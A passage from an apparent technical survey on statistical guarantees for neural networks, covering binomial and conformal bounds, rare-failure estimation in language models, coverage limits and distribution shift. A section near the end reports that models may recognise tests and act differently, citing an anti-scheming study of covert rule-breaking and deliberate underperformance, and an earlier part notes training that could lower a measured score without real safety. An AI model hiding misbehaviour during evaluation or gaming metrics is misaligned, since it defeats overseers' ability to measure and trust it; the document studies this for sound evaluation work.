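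The probability in the proof also averages over calibration samples. A user has only one calibration sample, and its coverage may be above or below the target. If the images are independent and the scores are continuous, this coverage has the same distribution as the k-th smallest of n random numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, which is a Beta distribution with parameters k and n + 1 − k. *Conformal prediction for full and sparse polynomial chaos expansions* (2026) credits this result to Vovk (2012). For n = 1,000 and a target of 0.9, the coverage has a mean of 0.9001 and a standard deviation of 0.0095, so 95% of calibration samples give a coverage between about 0.88 and 0.92.

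The conformal guarantee fixes only the mean of this distribution, as *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) points out, while the lower tail determines how often a calibration sample gives low coverage. A higher threshold can also control the tail. With 1,000 independent calibration images, using the 916th smallest score as the threshold instead of the 901st ensures coverage of at least 0.9 at 95% confidence. This is the binomial bound in another form, since 84 calibration scores lie above the threshold, and 84 failures in 1,000 tests give an upper bound on the failure rate of just under 10%.

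Checking the coverage on new images adds more sampling error. On 1,000 new test images, the observed coverage would lie between about 0.87 and 0.93 in 95% of cases, so a measured value of 0.88 is not by itself evidence of a mistake.

### Noise that the tester chooses

The inputs can also come from a distribution that the tester creates. Anderson and Sojoudi (2020), in *Certifying Neural Network Robustness to Random Input Noise from Samples*, add random noise to one image and bound the probability that the noise changes the predicted class. Their method draws N noisy copies and computes the margin of the correct class over another chosen class for each one. If the smallest margin isn't negative and

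N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/δ) + 1),

the probability of a misclassification as that other class is at most ε, at confidence level 1 − δ. For ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.00001, this takes 25,026 samples. The formula comes from a general theorem about optimization with random constraints. But a nonnegative smallest margin simply means that no sample failed, so the zero-failure bound applies and about 11,500 samples are enough. Counting any wrong class as a failure would cover all the classes with the same number of samples.

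Anderson and Sojoudi tested the method on networks for handwritten digits (MNIST), with noise drawn uniformly from a cube around the image. For ReLU networks, the certified cubes were about 7 to 44 times as wide as those from PROVEN, a 2019 method that first bounds the network by linear functions. The gain was greatest for the larger and deeper networks, where such linear bounds are probably loosest. Both certificates cover random noise, but not a point in the cube chosen by an attacker.

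A certificate for one cube doesn't apply to a smaller cube inside it. In 3,072 dimensions, a uniform draw from the larger cube has only about a 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ chance of landing in a cube that is 1% narrower with the same centre, so the network could fail on the whole smaller cube without affecting the test. Anderson and Sojoudi search for the largest cube that passes by repeatedly narrowing the range of widths, with new samples at each step. Their stated confidence applies to a single width. If the search tries 20 widths, the chance of a false certificate can be up to 20δ, which is still only 0.0002 with their δ of 0.00001.

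The companion paper *Data-Driven Assessment of Deep Neural Networks with Random Input Uncertainty* (2020) also fits a set around the sampled outputs to show where outputs are likely to fall. Dietrich and colleagues later compared this kind of fitting, called scenario optimization, with conformal prediction and the holdout method. All three lead to binomial or Beta formulas, but only scenario optimization uses the same sample to fit the set and prove the bound. Noise samples can also give a worst-case guarantee within a radius, but only for a modified classifier that averages its predictions over the noise.

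### How the procedure goes wrong

The most common mistake is reusing the test images. Suppose a team tests 20 networks on the same 10,000 images and releases the best one. Each bound is false with probability at most 5%, but the chance that at least one of the 20 is false can be much higher. Computing every bound with δ/20 instead of δ gives 95% confidence that all 20 hold. This raises the bound for a network with no failures only from 0.0003 to 0.0006.

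Repeated feedback weakens the bound further. A developer who learns only the number of failures gets one of 10,001 possible answers, and may use it to change the network. After nine such answers, the tenth version is one of about 10,001⁹ possible networks. If it has no failures on the sample, a bound that covers all of these networks is 0.0086, or 29 times the original bound. If the developer sees the images themselves, no correction of this kind helps, because a network can memorise the labels of all 10,000 images and fail on every other image. The CIFAR-10 test images are public and researchers have used them to compare networks for years, so a strict guarantee needs new images.

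Changing the claim after seeing the results has the same effect as changing the network. Suppose 12 of 10,000 tests fail, all on photographs taken at night, and the tester then claims only that the network works by day. The remaining tests have no failures because the tester removed them, so the narrower claim needs a new sample. Dietrich and colleagues found a similar error in an earlier paper on conformal prediction, which had used the observed number of failures to set α. They correct it by dividing δ by the number of calibration points plus one, which makes the guarantee hold for every possible number of failures at once. With 10,000 points and no failures, the bound rises from 0.0003 to 0.0012.

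A tester may fit a set to the sample if the bound accounts for the fitting. For example, the tester may place a safety limit at the highest score in the sample and use the zero-failure formula to bound the probability that a new score exceeds it. The bound is larger for a set with more adjustable numbers. When convex optimization fits a set with ten adjustable numbers around all 10,000 points, the scenario bound is about 0.0016, the same as for a fixed set with nine failures.

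Testing many properties also increases the chance that at least one bound is false. With 100 properties and a separate 95% bound for each, up to five bounds are false on average. Dividing δ by 100 corrects for this, but requires about 2.5 times as many tests to get the same limit on the failure rate. Counting an input as a failure if it violates any property is often simpler, because a single bound then covers all the properties without a correction.

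A sample of dependent draws can be much less informative than an independent sample of the same size. Suppose 10,000 frames come from 100 videos, and the network fails on either every frame of a video or none. The test then has only 100 independent results, so the bound after no failures is about 3% rather than 0.03%. The safest remedy is to treat each video as one draw. Similarly, 10,000 answers to one prompt bound a language model's failure rate only on that prompt. Bounding the rate across prompts requires a new prompt for each test.

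Finally, the failure count depends on the judge, the person or program that decides whether each test failed. If the judge misses 20% of real failures, regardless of the input, the zero-failure bound must be divided by 0.8, which gives 0.000375 for 10,000 tests. False alarms raise the bound. If one label in 200 is wrong, even a perfect classifier appears to fail about 50 times in 10,000 tests, and no number of tests can bring its bound below 0.5%. Checking every reported failure by hand removes the false alarms but not the misses. The miss rate is harder to measure because that requires a sample of real failures. If a judge catches all of 50 known failures, we can say with 95% confidence that it misses at most 5.8% of similar failures, but it may miss every failure of a kind that isn't among the 50.

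### Failures too rare to sample

Widely used systems can fail so rarely that no test of practical size would reveal the failures. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives an example in which one in every 100 million prompts usually leads a chat model to grant a forbidden request. A million test prompts would probably contain no such prompt, while ten billion uses would contain about a hundred.

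No statistical method that uses only pass or fail results can improve on the zero-failure bound at the same confidence level. After N passes, that bound is 1 − δ^(1/N), which is almost exactly ln(1/δ)/N. If a rule reported a smaller upper bound, a network with a failure rate between the two values would still pass all N tests with probability above δ, and the rule would then be wrong. Estimating smaller rates from N tests requires other information, such as how close each test came to failing.

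Importance sampling draws from an altered distribution in which failures are more common, then gives each failure a weight equal to its original probability divided by its altered one. The sum of these weights divided by the total number of draws is an unbiased estimate of the original failure rate if the altered distribution can produce every failure. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, draw answers from versions of a language model modified to fail more often. Their estimates match those from direct sampling but need 10 to 20 times fewer samples. For some prompts, a harmful answer appears only after 10,000 or more direct samples.

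An unbiased estimate can still be too low nearly every time. Suppose there are two kinds of failure, each with probability 0.0001, and the altered model makes the first kind 1,000 times as common and the second kind one-tenth as common. In 500 draws, the first kind appears about 50 times with a weight of 0.001 each, so it contributes about 0.0001 to the estimate, which is correct. The second kind appears in only about 0.5% of samples of this size. The estimate is therefore usually about half the true rate of 0.0002, and nothing in the sample reveals the error.

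Drawing from an altered distribution doesn't improve the guarantee when no test fails. If no input has a weight above W, the zero-failure bound becomes W ln(1/δ)/N, and W is at least 1 because the average weight is 1. Importance sampling is efficient only if sampling from the altered distribution turns up the failures that matter.

Multilevel splitting estimates the rate of rare failures by scoring each input on how close it comes to failing. It expresses the rate as a product of conditional probabilities, one for each level of the score. For example, if there are nine levels and the probability of reaching each one from the level before is one tenth, the failure rate is one in a billion. At each level, the method discards the samples that score below it and replaces them with randomly altered copies of the rest.

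Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, tested several ways to estimate the probability that a language model's top choice would be a particular word or word fragment. They used models with one, two and four layers and probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹. Importance sampling over input texts often found no input that triggered the event and returned zero. A method that recombines parts of the model's internal activations as if they were independent tended to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu's own splitting method was more accurate on the models with one and four layers when they penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally. But it samples from a fitted model of the activations, so its accuracy is limited by the accuracy of that model. They suggest that auditors checking for catastrophic risks may prefer the method that overestimates.

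*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that samples only from the original model, without using an altered or fitted one. The method periodically shifts the sampling effort to partial answers that seem more likely to end in failure. Like the other methods in this group, it estimates the failure rate but does not give a proven upper bound.

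### Extrapolating from the highest scores

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast failures that are rarer than anything in the sample. They measure the elicitation probability q of each test prompt, which is the probability that a random answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. They then convert it to a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln q),

which rises with q. The method assumes that, for high scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts above ψ falls along a straight line. It fits this line to the ten highest scores in the sample and extends it to rarer prompts.

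A straight line means that −ln q shrinks by the same factor for every tenfold increase in the number of prompts. Suppose that one prompt in 100 has a −ln q of 20 or less (a q of about 2 × 10⁻⁹ or more), and one in 1,000 has 10 or less (a q of about 0.000045 or more). The line then halves −ln q at each tenfold step, so it predicts that one prompt in 10,000 has a q of about 0.7% or more, and one in 100,000 about 8% or more. A sample of 1,000 prompts with no visible failure can therefore be enough to forecast serious failures in a larger deployment.

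Jones and colleagues tested this with prompts that asked for information about 19 dangerous substances. From samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts, they forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. Their average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.4 for a method that fits a normal distribution to all the scores. Their forecasts were within one order of magnitude 72% of the time. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% were wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Their method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the normal fit.

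Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific answer, which a single run of the model can compute. A smaller test that sampled whole answers had an average error of 0.17 orders of magnitude. No test covered a deployment more than 1,000 times larger than the sample, or one with different kinds of prompts from those in the sample.

Unlike the binomial bound, the forecast isn't distribution-free. It requires that the tail stay straight beyond the sample and that the sample include the kinds of prompt that cause the worst failures. If a kind of prompt makes up one in 100,000 uses, 99% of samples of 1,000 prompts will contain none of that kind, but a deployment of 100,000 prompts has a 63% chance of containing at least one. The scores of the other prompts may contain no information about that kind.

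The sample also can do little to confirm that the tail is straight. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) studied the tail index, which is zero for a tail with exponential decay and positive for a heavier one. With 2,000 prompts, adding noise to a language model's inputs seemed to raise the index of its toxicity scores by 0.28. With 30,000 prompts the difference was 0.009, although the smaller sample had passed a standard goodness-of-fit test. Zhou also found apparently heavy tails that disappeared after a change of scale, because the original toxicity scores could not exceed 1.

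An index estimated from ten scores has a standard error of about 0.3, according to the large-sample formula that Zhou uses. Ten scores are therefore hardly enough to tell apart indices of −0.3, 0 and 0.3, which give very different extrapolations. For a level that is 100 times as rare, these indices place the score 2.5, 4.6 and 9.9 units above the starting level, respectively.

Schwarzer and Niekum found that the forecast can fail on real prompts. They took prompts labeled toxic from WildChat, a collection of user conversations, and measured the probability that a model's answer would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen to show a large error, a forecast from 250 prompts to 2,050, only about eight times as many, was too low by 1.8 orders of magnitude.

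Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model to make the forecast accurate. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of inputs into a small sample and a simulated deployment, and penalise the forecast's error. On new inputs, this divided the squared error by 14 in a simple navigation task and by about 60 in a game where a language model must keep a password secret. They had designed both tasks so that the original forecast would usually fail. On the WildChat prompts, a gentler version of the training divided the squared error by 3.2. The training requires many inputs of the kinds that occur in deployment, including the rare ones. It may also teach a model to lower its measured score without becoming safer, for example by revealing the password later in its answer, so they recommend checking the trained model with measurements that the training didn't use.

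## Single inputs and changed distributions

A bound computed from a random sample limits the average failure rate over inputs from the sampled distribution. Users often also want to know that the network works on a particular image, or that it will keep working on images from a different distribution. The sample can't establish either without further assumptions.

### Coverage at a single input

Split conformal prediction at an error rate of 10% guarantees 90% marginal coverage, meaning that the prediction set contains the true class for 90% of images on average. Conditional coverage is the same rate at one given input, and it can be far lower. If night photographs make up 5% of all images, a method can miss the true class on every one of them and still reach 90%, as long as it misses on at most about 5.3% of the others.

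Making the sets as small as possible can cause this problem. *Distribution Free Prediction Bands* (Lei and Wasserman, 2012) gives an example in which the input x and the answer y are independent standard Gaussian numbers. The smallest region of the plane that contains 90% of the pairs is a disc of radius 2.15 centred at the origin. If the prediction set for each x is the slice of the disc at that x, coverage is 96.8% at x = 0. For the 3.2% of inputs more than 2.15 from zero, the set is empty and coverage is zero. Predicting that y lies between −1.64 and 1.64 gives 90% coverage at every x.

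One might therefore demand conditional coverage of at least 90% at every input, whatever the distribution. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, proves that only nearly useless methods can meet this demand. The argument is short for an image x that has a tiny probability q of being drawn:

1. Pick any class, such as "ship", and imagine a second world that differs from the real one only at x, where the correct class is now always "ship".
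2. A sample of n images contains x with probability at most nq. Otherwise the sample is the same in both worlds, and so is the method's output.
3. In the second world, the method must include "ship" in its set for x at least 90% of the time. In the real world it must therefore do so with probability at least 0.9 − nq.

The same holds for each of the ten classes, so the set for x contains at least 9 − 10nq classes on average. With n = 1,000 and q = 10⁻¹², this bound is within 10⁻⁸ of 9. A method that ignores the image and outputs all ten classes 90% of the time, and the empty set otherwise, does equally well. For continuous distributions, where every single input has probability zero, Vovk's proof instead changes the labels in a very small region around x.

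When the answer is a number instead of a class, the intervals must have infinite expected length at almost every such input. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) derives the impossibility differently, by rewriting conditional coverage as marginal coverage over a different family of distributions.

The theorem doesn't apply to inputs that recur often. If a factory camera produces the same blank frame in a tenth of all cases, the tester can calibrate on those frames alone. The theorem implies that nobody can prove good conditional coverage from the sample alone, but conformal methods may still have good conditional coverage on real photographs.

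### Coverage for groups of inputs

A weaker requirement is average coverage of 1 − α, such as 90%, within every group that makes up at least a share δ of the inputs. (In this section, δ is the size of a group, except where it appears with a confidence level.) Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) show in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* that marginal coverage of 1 − αδ guarantees this. If such a group had an error rate above α, it alone would contribute more than αδ to the overall error rate.

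With α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, αδ is 0.005, so the method needs 99.5% marginal coverage to guarantee 90% coverage in every group that makes up at least 5% of images. A finite threshold then requires at least 199 calibration images, compared with 9 for 90% marginal coverage. For groups as small as one image in a thousand, the method needs 99.99% marginal coverage and at least 9,999 calibration images.

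Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do substantially better. For any distribution without repeated inputs, the expected length of the intervals is at least

min over c from 0 to 1 of (1 − α)/(1 − cα) · L_P(1 − cαδ),

where L_P(u) is the smallest average length that gives marginal coverage u when the distribution is known. The factor in front allows for methods that sometimes output an empty set at random. If the answers have Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, intervals with 90% coverage have length 3.29σ. For α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05 the minimum is at c = 1, which gives 5.61σ. Protecting every group of 5% thus makes the intervals 71% longer, even for someone who knows the distribution exactly.

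The same division applies to the failure rates in the previous section. After 10,000 tests without a failure, the overall failure rate is at most 0.03% at 95% confidence, so any group that makes up 5% of the inputs has a failure rate of at most 0.6%. This bound holds for all such groups at once, including those the tester thinks of after seeing the results. For a group that makes up 0.03% of the inputs, the bound is 100% and gives no information.

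The tester needs much less data if they name the groups in advance. Each group gets its own threshold from its own calibration images, and the usual proof applies within the group. With 1,000 calibration images per group, 20 groups need 20,000. Vovk advises against groups with fewer than about 100 calibration examples.

The groups can also be the classes. To decide whether "ship" belongs in the prediction set, the method compares the new image only with calibration images of ships. Vovk tested this on a spam filter with 999 calibration messages and a target error rate of 5%. Over eight random splits, the ordinary method missed the true label for 3.6% of legitimate messages and 9.1% of spam. With a separate threshold for each class, the rates were 5.1% and 5.2%. For problems with many classes, Angelopoulos and colleagues describe a 2023 extension that groups similar classes into clusters.

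A patient or a driver might prefer a guarantee for inputs similar to their own. Barber and colleagues therefore consider every Euclidean ball with probability at least δ. Their method computes a threshold for each ball and uses the largest one among the balls that contain the new input. They leave open how to compute that maximum efficiently.

The amount of data needed depends on the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the balls can divide into two groups in every possible way. For balls in d dimensions, it is d + 1. If d is at least 2n + 1, where n is the number of data points, protecting every ball is as hard as protecting every group, at least when the guarantee must hold for all exchangeable data. At d = 3,072, this is the case for n up to 1,535. The method becomes efficient when d + 1 is much smaller than δn/ln²n. With δ = 0.05 and all constants set to 1, the two quantities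 are equal at about 17 million images.

This requirement grows only slightly faster than d, but the balls are large. A ball that contains one image in twenty must include many that look nothing like the image at its centre. Smaller balls have the same problem as single inputs.

*PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) lists another partial workaround for the impossibility, which uses functions instead of groups. For a function h, the average of the errors weighted by h(x) must equal the target rate. A group corresponds to an h that is 1 inside the group and 0 outside, and other choices of h let the weight vary gradually between inputs.

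### What smoothness buys

The impossibility proof changes the correct class at one image without changing it at nearly identical ones. If we assume this can't happen, we can make a claim about single inputs. Let f(x) be the probability that the network's answer is wrong at input x, and suppose that f is Lipschitz. Because f depends on how the correct answers vary as well as on the network, this is also an assumption about the world, and nobody can compute f's Lipschitz constant from the network's weights alone.

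The tester can now estimate f(x) by averaging the test results within a distance h of x. If f has Lipschitz constant 1, the inputs in this ball have failure probabilities within h of f(x), so the average is off by at most h, plus sampling noise. The ball contains about nhᵈ of the n samples, and the noise is about 1/√(nhᵈ). The two errors are equal when

h = n^(−1/(d+2)).

No method improves on this rate. *Minimaxity and Efficiency in Exponential Family Regression* (2025) credits the result at a fixed input to Stone (1980). *On the rate of convergence of an over-parametrized deep neural network regression* (2025) credits the result for average squared error to Stone (1982).

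Halving the error therefore requires 2^(d+2) times as much data. The radius must be halved, which leaves 1/2ᵈ as many samples in the ball, but the ball needs four times as many as before to halve the noise. The next table sets all constants to 1.

| Input dimension | Error with 50,000 samples | Factor to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.07 | 16 |
| 10 | 0.41 | 4,096 |
| 40 | 0.77 | 4 × 10¹² |
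| 3,072 | 0.996 | 2 × 10⁹²⁵ |

An error of 0.996 is useless for a probability, which lies between 0 and 1 anyway.

*A Closed-Form Formula for Consistent Lipschitz Regression on Metric Spaces* (Hong, Ghoukasian and Kratsios, 2026) gives an explicit procedure with an error bound that holds at every input at once. The procedure splits the sample into reference points and a second part that supplies the labels. At each reference point, it averages about 1/ε² labels from within a distance ε/2. It then computes the highest and lowest functions that fit these averages without exceeding the assumed Lipschitz constant, and returns their midpoint. With high probability, the result is within about ε of the true function everywhere, up to a logarithmic factor. This requires on the order of ε^(−(s+2)) samples, where s is the dimension of the set the inputs fill. For ε = 0.1, this is 10¹² samples at s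 = 10 and 10⁴² at s = 40.

Lei and Wasserman apply smoothness to prediction sets. They divide the input space into small cells and calibrate each one separately. The coverage guarantee within each cell doesn't require smoothness. If the distribution meets certain regularity conditions, coverage at single inputs approaches the target as the sample grows and the cells shrink. But the number of cells grows exponentially with d, like the covering numbers described earlier.

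*Multi-Observation Regression* (2018) gives a construction that shows how little one can learn about single inputs from a sample. Inputs are random corners of a cube, each labeled 0 or 1. In the first case, a fresh coin flip sets the label every time an input is drawn. In the second, a single coin flip for each corner sets its label permanently. A classifier that always answers 1 fails about half the time overall in both cases, but its failure rate at each individual input is one half in the first case and either 0 or 1 in the second.

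The two samples have the same distribution until some input occurs twice. By the birthday paradox, that takes on the order of 2^(d/2) draws, or 2 × 10⁴⁶² for d = 3,072. A Lipschitz constant of 1 doesn't help, since the corners are at least 1 apart. A tester who can choose the inputs can easily tell the two cases apart at a single input by obtaining several labels for it, but those labels don't distinguish the cases at other inputs.

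The number of samples needed also stops growing exponentially with d if the error only has to be small on average and the input distribution is well behaved. *Entropy and Learning of Lipschitz Functions under Log-Concave Measures* (Bizeul and Klartag, 2025) studies functions with L = 1 and inputs from a Gaussian or similar distribution. It shows that fitting a low-degree polynomial achieves a fixed accuracy with a number of samples that grows only as a power of d. That power is large, since the theorem starts at d⁵ samples, or about 3 × 10¹⁷ for d = 3,072. With that many samples, it bounds the mean squared error by about 0.5, while always guessing the mean has an error of at most 1.

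Other ways to improve on Stone's rate restrict the form of f. For example, if f is a sum of functions that each depend on one coordinate, the rate is the same as for a low-dimensional problem. The failure probability of an image classifier is unlikely to have such a simple form.

### Bounds for a changed distribution

Suppose the tester samples from a distribution P but the network receives inputs from a different distribution Q. The bound from the sample applies to P. Extending it to Q requires an allowance for the difference between the two distributions, and the size of the allowance depends on how one measures that difference.

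The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same event:

V(P, Q) = sup over events A of |P(A) − Q(A)|.

A failure of the network is one such event, so the failure rate rises by at most V. The coverage of a conformal method with a fixed threshold likewise falls by at most V. (P and Q here describe images together with their correct classes.)

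This bound works well when contamination is small. If 1% of the images come from an unknown new source and the rest from P, V is at most 0.01, and a tested bound of 0.0003 becomes 0.0103. More tests can't reduce the added 0.01, because the network might fail on every image from the new source.

Total variation ignores how similar the images are. Suppose new software adds half a storage step, or 0.5/255, to every colour value. The change is invisible, but no new image exactly matches an old one, so V is 1 and the bound is useless.

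The Wasserstein distance takes similarity into account. Think of P as a pile of sand that someone has to move until it has the shape of Q. The distance is the average length of the moves under the best plan:

W(P, Q) = inf E‖X − X′‖,

where the infimum runs over all ways of pairing a draw X from P with a draw X′ from Q. In the example, every image moves by 0.5/255 × 55.4, or 0.11, so W is 0.11.

Let the loss be any measure of error that has a Lipschitz constant K as a function of the input. The losses of two paired images differ by at most K times the distance between them. Averaging over the pairs gives

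average loss under Q ≤ average loss under P + K · W(P, Q).

*Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Gao, 2020) states this bound in general form. *Lipschitz Networks and Distributional Robustness* (Cranko, Kornblith and colleagues, 2018) applies it to neural networks, where K is at most the Lipschitz constant of the loss times that of the network. Using the product of the layer norms to bound the network's constant makes this bound loose too. If the product is 59,049, as for the ten-layer network described earlier, even W = 0.001 allows the loss to rise by about 59 times the loss's Lipschitz constant.

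A misclassification either happens or doesn't, so it isn't a Lipschitz loss. Certified radii solve this problem. Let A(r) be the certified robust accuracy at radius r under P. If the average move is W, at most a share W/r of the images can move by r or more. Every other image with a certificate keeps its correct prediction, provided that its correct class hasn't changed. Therefore

failure rate under Q ≤ 1 − A(r) + W/r.

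The best LipNeXt in the CIFAR-10 table certifies 81.7% of the test images at a radius of 36/255, or about 0.141. Leaving aside sampling error, its failure rate is at most 18.3% plus W/0.141, which is 25.4% for W = 0.01. When every image moves by exactly 0.11, as with the new software, this bound rises to 95%. But no image moves as far as 0.141, so all the certificates still apply and the failure rate is at most 18.3%. Limiting the largest move therefore gives a much tighter bound here than limiting the average move.

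Cranko and colleagues note that adversarial attacks are a special case of a changed distribution. If an attacker can move each image by up to r, the resulting distribution is within Wasserstein distance r of the original. A bound that covers all distributions within that distance therefore also limits the average loss under attack.

The distance also counts changes to the correct answer, with an adjustable penalty per change. The correct answer for an image can change while the image stays the same, for example when a company redefines which products count as defective. A Lipschitz bound on the network does not protect against such changes.

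### Estimating the distance from samples

Using either bound requires knowing how far Q is from P, but estimates of W from samples converge slowly in high dimension. Gao recounts that when d is above 2, a ball around the empirical distribution, which gives each of the n sampled inputs a probability of 1/n, must have a radius of order n^(−1/d) to contain the true distribution with high probability. A new input is typically about this far from the nearest sampled one. With 50,000 samples and d = 3,072, n^(−1/d) is 0.996. Two samples from the same distribution can therefore be far apart in W, which makes a small real shift hard to distinguish from sampling error.

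The average loss of a network is much easier to estimate than the whole distribution. For a single fixed network, the error in Hoeffding's bound is of order 1/√n in any dimension. Gao extends this rate to training, where the network depends on the sample. He considers the worst average loss over all distributions within a distance ρ of the empirical one. Under conditions on the distribution and the losses, a ρ of order 1/√n is enough for this worst case to exceed the true average loss for all candidate networks at once, up to a term of order 1/n. The true distribution can be farther than ρ from the empirical one, as long as some distribution within ρ gives at least as high a loss.

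For n = 50,000, the radius 1/√n is about 0.0045, which covers only sampling error. Protection against a distribution shift of a given size requires an additional term equal to K times that size. The size has to come from knowledge of the system, such as the specification of a new camera.

If labels are available, drawing a new test sample from Q is usually better, because it restores the original bound without requiring a distance.

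### Reweighting and tests for shift

Sometimes the tester knows how the inputs have changed and can correct for it. Suppose that only the distribution of inputs has changed, and the correct answer for each input is the same. Let w(x) be the density ratio, the probability density of x under Q divided by its density under P. Weighting each test result by w(x) gives an unbiased estimate of the failure rate under Q, as in importance sampling.

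Conformal prediction can use the same weights. Suppose half of the 1,000 calibration images are night photographs, but 90% of the images in use will be. Each night image gets a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 and each day image 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, for a total of 1,000. For 90% coverage, the threshold for a new night image is the smallest score such that the calibration images scoring at or below it have a total weight of at least 0.9 × (1,000 + 1.8), or about 901.6. The proof is the earlier rank argument, except that, given all 1,001 images in unknown order, the probability that a particular one is the new image is proportional to its weight instead of equal for all of them.

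The weights reduce the effective size of the sample, here from 1,000 to about 610. The reduction can be far larger in high dimension. If the inputs are Gaussian with standard deviation 1 in each coordinate, and the mean of every coordinate shifts by 0.1, the effective size falls by a factor of exp(0.01d). This factor is about 1.1 at d = 10 and 2 × 10¹³ at d = 3,072. Reweighting is therefore practical when a few known features, such as the time of day, describe the whole change. It fails if Q contains inputs that P never produces, because the calibration set has no such inputs to reweight.

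When the change is unknown, an algorithm can look for it before giving a guarantee. Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift*, present the first efficient algorithms of this type for neural networks that output a number. The algorithm receives labelled examples from the training distribution and unlabelled inputs from the new one. It then either rejects the new distribution or outputs a function. With probability at least 1 − δ, it doesn't accept and output a function whose error under the new distribution exceeds

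opt + λ + ε.

The error is the square root of the mean squared difference from the correct answer. The term opt is the lowest training error any network of the chosen type can reach, and λ is the lowest sum of training error and error on the new distribution that a single such network can reach. If the two input distributions are the same, the algorithm accepts with probability at least 1 − δ, so it can't satisfy the guarantee by always rejecting.

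One version represents each input by a list of features that depends on both samples. It compares the averages of the products of these features in the two samples, and accepts only if they agree closely. This ensures that a function with a small squared error on the training inputs also has a small one on the new inputs. Apart from a mild limit on the size of the labels, the guarantee needs no assumption about the new input distribution, though it does require the training distribution to meet conditions such as having tails that fall off faster than exponentially.

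Measuring λ requires labels from the new distribution. If the correct answers change while the inputs stay the same, the algorithm still accepts, but λ is large, so the guarantee permits a large error. The algorithm also trains its own function by polynomial regression, so it doesn't certify an existing classifier.

Running time is another obstacle. For bounded inputs it is polynomial in d, but for general 1-Lipschitz networks it contains a factor that is exponential in the size of the first layer. Ignoring constants and logarithms, that factor is about 2^10,000 for a two-layer network with 64 neurons in the first layer and ε = 0.1.

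### Systems that can tell a test from use

The test itself can also change the distribution. Test inputs often contain cues, such as an artificial scenario or a standard format, that are rare in ordinary use. If a system behaves differently when these cues are present, its test results are not exchangeable with its results in use. When the cues reliably distinguish test inputs from real ones, the total variation distance between the two distributions is close to 1, so the bound above permits any failure rate in use.

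Suppose that cues let a system recognise a share s of the tests, and that it never fails on those but fails on the rest at the same rate as in use. This has the same effect as a judge that misses a share s of the failures, so a tester must divide the bound on the failure rate by 1 − s, and has no bound if s is unknown. After 10,000 tests without a failure, the bound rises from 0.0003 to 0.003 if s is 0.9, and to 0.03 if s is 0.99.

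Language models already show this behaviour to some extent. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Apollo Research and OpenAI, September 2025) measured how often models took covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly in a test. Training OpenAI's o3 model to reason about written principles against such behaviour lowered the rate from 13% to 0.4% across 26 evaluations.

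However, the trained model's written reasoning mentioned more often that the situation might be a test. Apollo Research and OpenAI found causal evidence that such awareness makes covert actions less frequent, so they couldn't rule out that part of the improvement came from the model recognising the tests. In the simple model above, if 90% of tests were recognised, a measured covert action rate of 0.4% would mean a rate of 4% in use.

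These measurements come from constructed scenarios and count only the awareness that a model writes down, so they don't supply a reliable value of s. A tester doesn't need s if they draw the test cases at random from real use and judge the answers afterwards. The tested inputs then contain no cue that the other inputs lack, and the binomial bound applies again to the period from which they came. But any failures in the sample have already happened to real users.

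## How close a rare failure lies to ordinary inputs

A low failure rate doesn't protect a network against someone who can alter its inputs slightly, because a bound on the rate limits the total probability of the failures but not where they lie. Suppose a network fails whenever the first coordinate of the input, multiplied by 1,000, has a fractional part below one millionth. If the inputs have a smooth distribution, the network fails on about one input in a million, yet every input is within 0.001 of a failure.

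The failures in this example are spread evenly over the input space. For many high-dimensional distributions, failures gathered in one place would also be close to most inputs, because any set with more than a negligible probability is close to most inputs. This property is called concentration of measure. In two or three dimensions, failures gathered in one place can be far from most inputs.

### The Gaussian case

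Let the d coordinates of an input be independent Gaussian numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, and let Φ(t) be the probability that one such number is at most t. The main tool is the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, as stated in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018). If a set of inputs has probability Φ(a), the inputs within a distance η of it have probability at least Φ(a + η). This probability is exactly Φ(a + η) when the set is a half-space, such as all inputs whose first coordinate exceeds some value. So for a given failure probability, an input is least likely to lie within η of a failure when the failures form a half-space.

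If the failures have probability p, then a = Φ⁻¹(p), which is negative for p below one half. With η = −Φ⁻¹(p), the inequality gives a probability of at least Φ(0) = 1/2. Half of all inputs therefore lie within

−Φ⁻¹(p)

of a failure. Another 2.33 units of distance bring the share to 99%.

| Failure rate | Half of inputs within | 99% of inputs within |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2.33 | 4.65 |
| 1 in a million | 4.75 | 7.08 |
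| 1 in a billion | 6.00 | 8.32 |
| 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 21.3 | 23.6 |

These distances don't depend on d, but the typical length of an input is √d. At d = 10 that length is about 3.2, so a distance of 2.33 is a large change. At d = 3,072 the length is 55.4, and the same distance is only 4% of it. The distance also grows slowly as the failure rate falls. Doubling it from 2.33 to 4.65 requires reducing the failure rate from 1% to about 1.6 in a million.

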